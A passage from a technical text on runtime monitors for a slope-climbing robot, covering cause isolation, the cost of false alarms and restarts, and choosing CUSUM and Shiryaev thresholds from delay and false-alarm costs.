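Assumptions about the surroundings have to hold during the whole run, so a check at the start is not enough. For example, if the slope robot's contract assumes level ground, the slope breaks that assumption, and the robot's policy is not at fault. But worn wheels could also raise the slip probability to 1/2. At distance 6, the two causes produce exactly the same distribution of steps, so the divergence between them is zero and a monitor cannot tell them apart there, however long it waits. A tilt sensor would distinguish them immediately. Without one, the robot can drive back to level ground and try again. If the wheels are worn,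 it still slips half the time there, and about 20 to 25 steps usually give evidence of 20 to 1 for the right cause.

Xie and colleagues describe this problem as detection with isolation, in which a test must detect a change and identify its cause. Identifying the wrong cause is a third kind of error, and it needs a limit alongside the one on false alarms. A monitor for the assumption also has a delay. If the tilt sensor responds only after the progress alarm, the system may first attribute the problem to the policy, and it must be able to correct that diagnosis.

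Often the monitor cannot observe the true starting state. Skurka and colleagues give the example of an aircraft approaching a runway, where the monitor knows only the perceived positions of ground vehicles. When the estimated state is near the edge of the entry region, a third answer, "unclear", reflects the uncertainty better than either of the other two answers. The engineer can leave such runs out of the policy's record and still call the fallback.

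### How false alarms can prevent success

A monitor that restarts a subtask after every alarm can itself stop the task from finishing. Suppose a subtask needs L uninterrupted steps, and false alarms come at random with an average run length of γ steps. The expected time to finish is then

γ (e^(L/γ) − 1).

For L = 1,800 and γ = 35,000, this time is about 1,850 steps, so the monitor adds almost no time. With γ = 1,800 it is about 3,100 steps, and with γ = 300 it is about 120,000. The time grows exponentially once the run length is shorter than the subtask, because nearly every attempt ends in a false alarm.

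False alarms do more harm in a chain of subtasks if each alarm restarts the whole task. On the slope with a = 1/8, which the robot can climb, the timeout at step 1,920 stops about 19 runs in 20. If five subtasks had such a slope and each restarted on its own, each would need about 20 attempts on average. If every alarm restarted the whole chain, the task would succeed only when all five subtasks finished before the timeout in a single try, about once in 3.2 million tries.

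The monitor therefore causes a stall itself. Each restart looks like a sensible response to an alarm, but together the restarts prevent progress. The engineer should therefore treat the policy, the monitor and the fallback as one system with its own progress obligation, and limit the number of restarts. After two or three alarms at the same place, a different response is better, such as a longer time limit, another route or a call to the operator. Under a deadline, even one false alarm uses up time that may be needed later. In the example with 1,230 steps of slack, an unnecessary fallback takes 800 steps and leaves 430, which is too few for another fallback even if the next real stall is detected immediately.

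### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A false-alarm limit of 5 per cent is a convention. Better limits follow from what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose a share q of runs stall, each step of delay costs c, and each false alarm costs F. A CUSUM test with threshold b, in runs of L steps, has a false-alarm probability of at most about L·e^(−b) per healthy run and a delay of about b/I, where I is the information per step. The expected cost per run is then about

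(1 − q)·F·L·e^(−b) + q·c·b/I.

Raising b reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the false-alarm probability per healthy run is

q·c / ((1 − q)·I·F).

If one run in ten stalls and a false alarm is as bad as 500 steps of delay, the best false-alarm probability for I = 0.144 is about 0.15 per cent. Lowering the probability from 5 per cent to this level raises the delay from about 73 steps to about 97, but cuts the expected loss per run from about 30 steps to about 10. When observations are this informative, a strict limit adds little delay. If each step carried only 0.01 nats, the best false-alarm probability would rise to about 2.2 per cent, because a strict limit would then add much more delay.

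An engineer who can estimate how often stalls begin can use a rule by Albert Shiryaev, which Xie and colleagues also describe. After every step, the monitor uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that a stall has already begun, and it raises an alarm when this probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95 per cent, at most 5 per cent of alarms are false, if the estimates are right. Operators often care more about this percentage than about the share of healthy runs with a false alarm, because they can use it to judge how far to trust an alarm. If one run in ten stalls at a random step, the rule needs roughly 88 steps to detect a sudden rise in the slip rate from 1/4 to 1/2.

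Both calculations assume that every step of delay does the same harm. Xie and colleagues mention faults whose damage grows exponentially with time, for which a lower threshold is better. Under a hard deadline, delay does no harm until the slack runs out, so the best policy is to raise the threshold until the delay only just fits. In the chain of five subtasks, the alarm had to come within 430 steps. For a sudden rise in slips to 1/2, a CUSUM threshold of 45 meets this limit in about 95 per cent of stalls, and its average run length is more than 10¹⁹ steps. For the more gradual slope, the threshold can be raised much less, since even a threshold of 10.46 takes roughly 250 steps. The engineer therefore has to set the threshold for the most gradual stall that the fallback must still repair in time.
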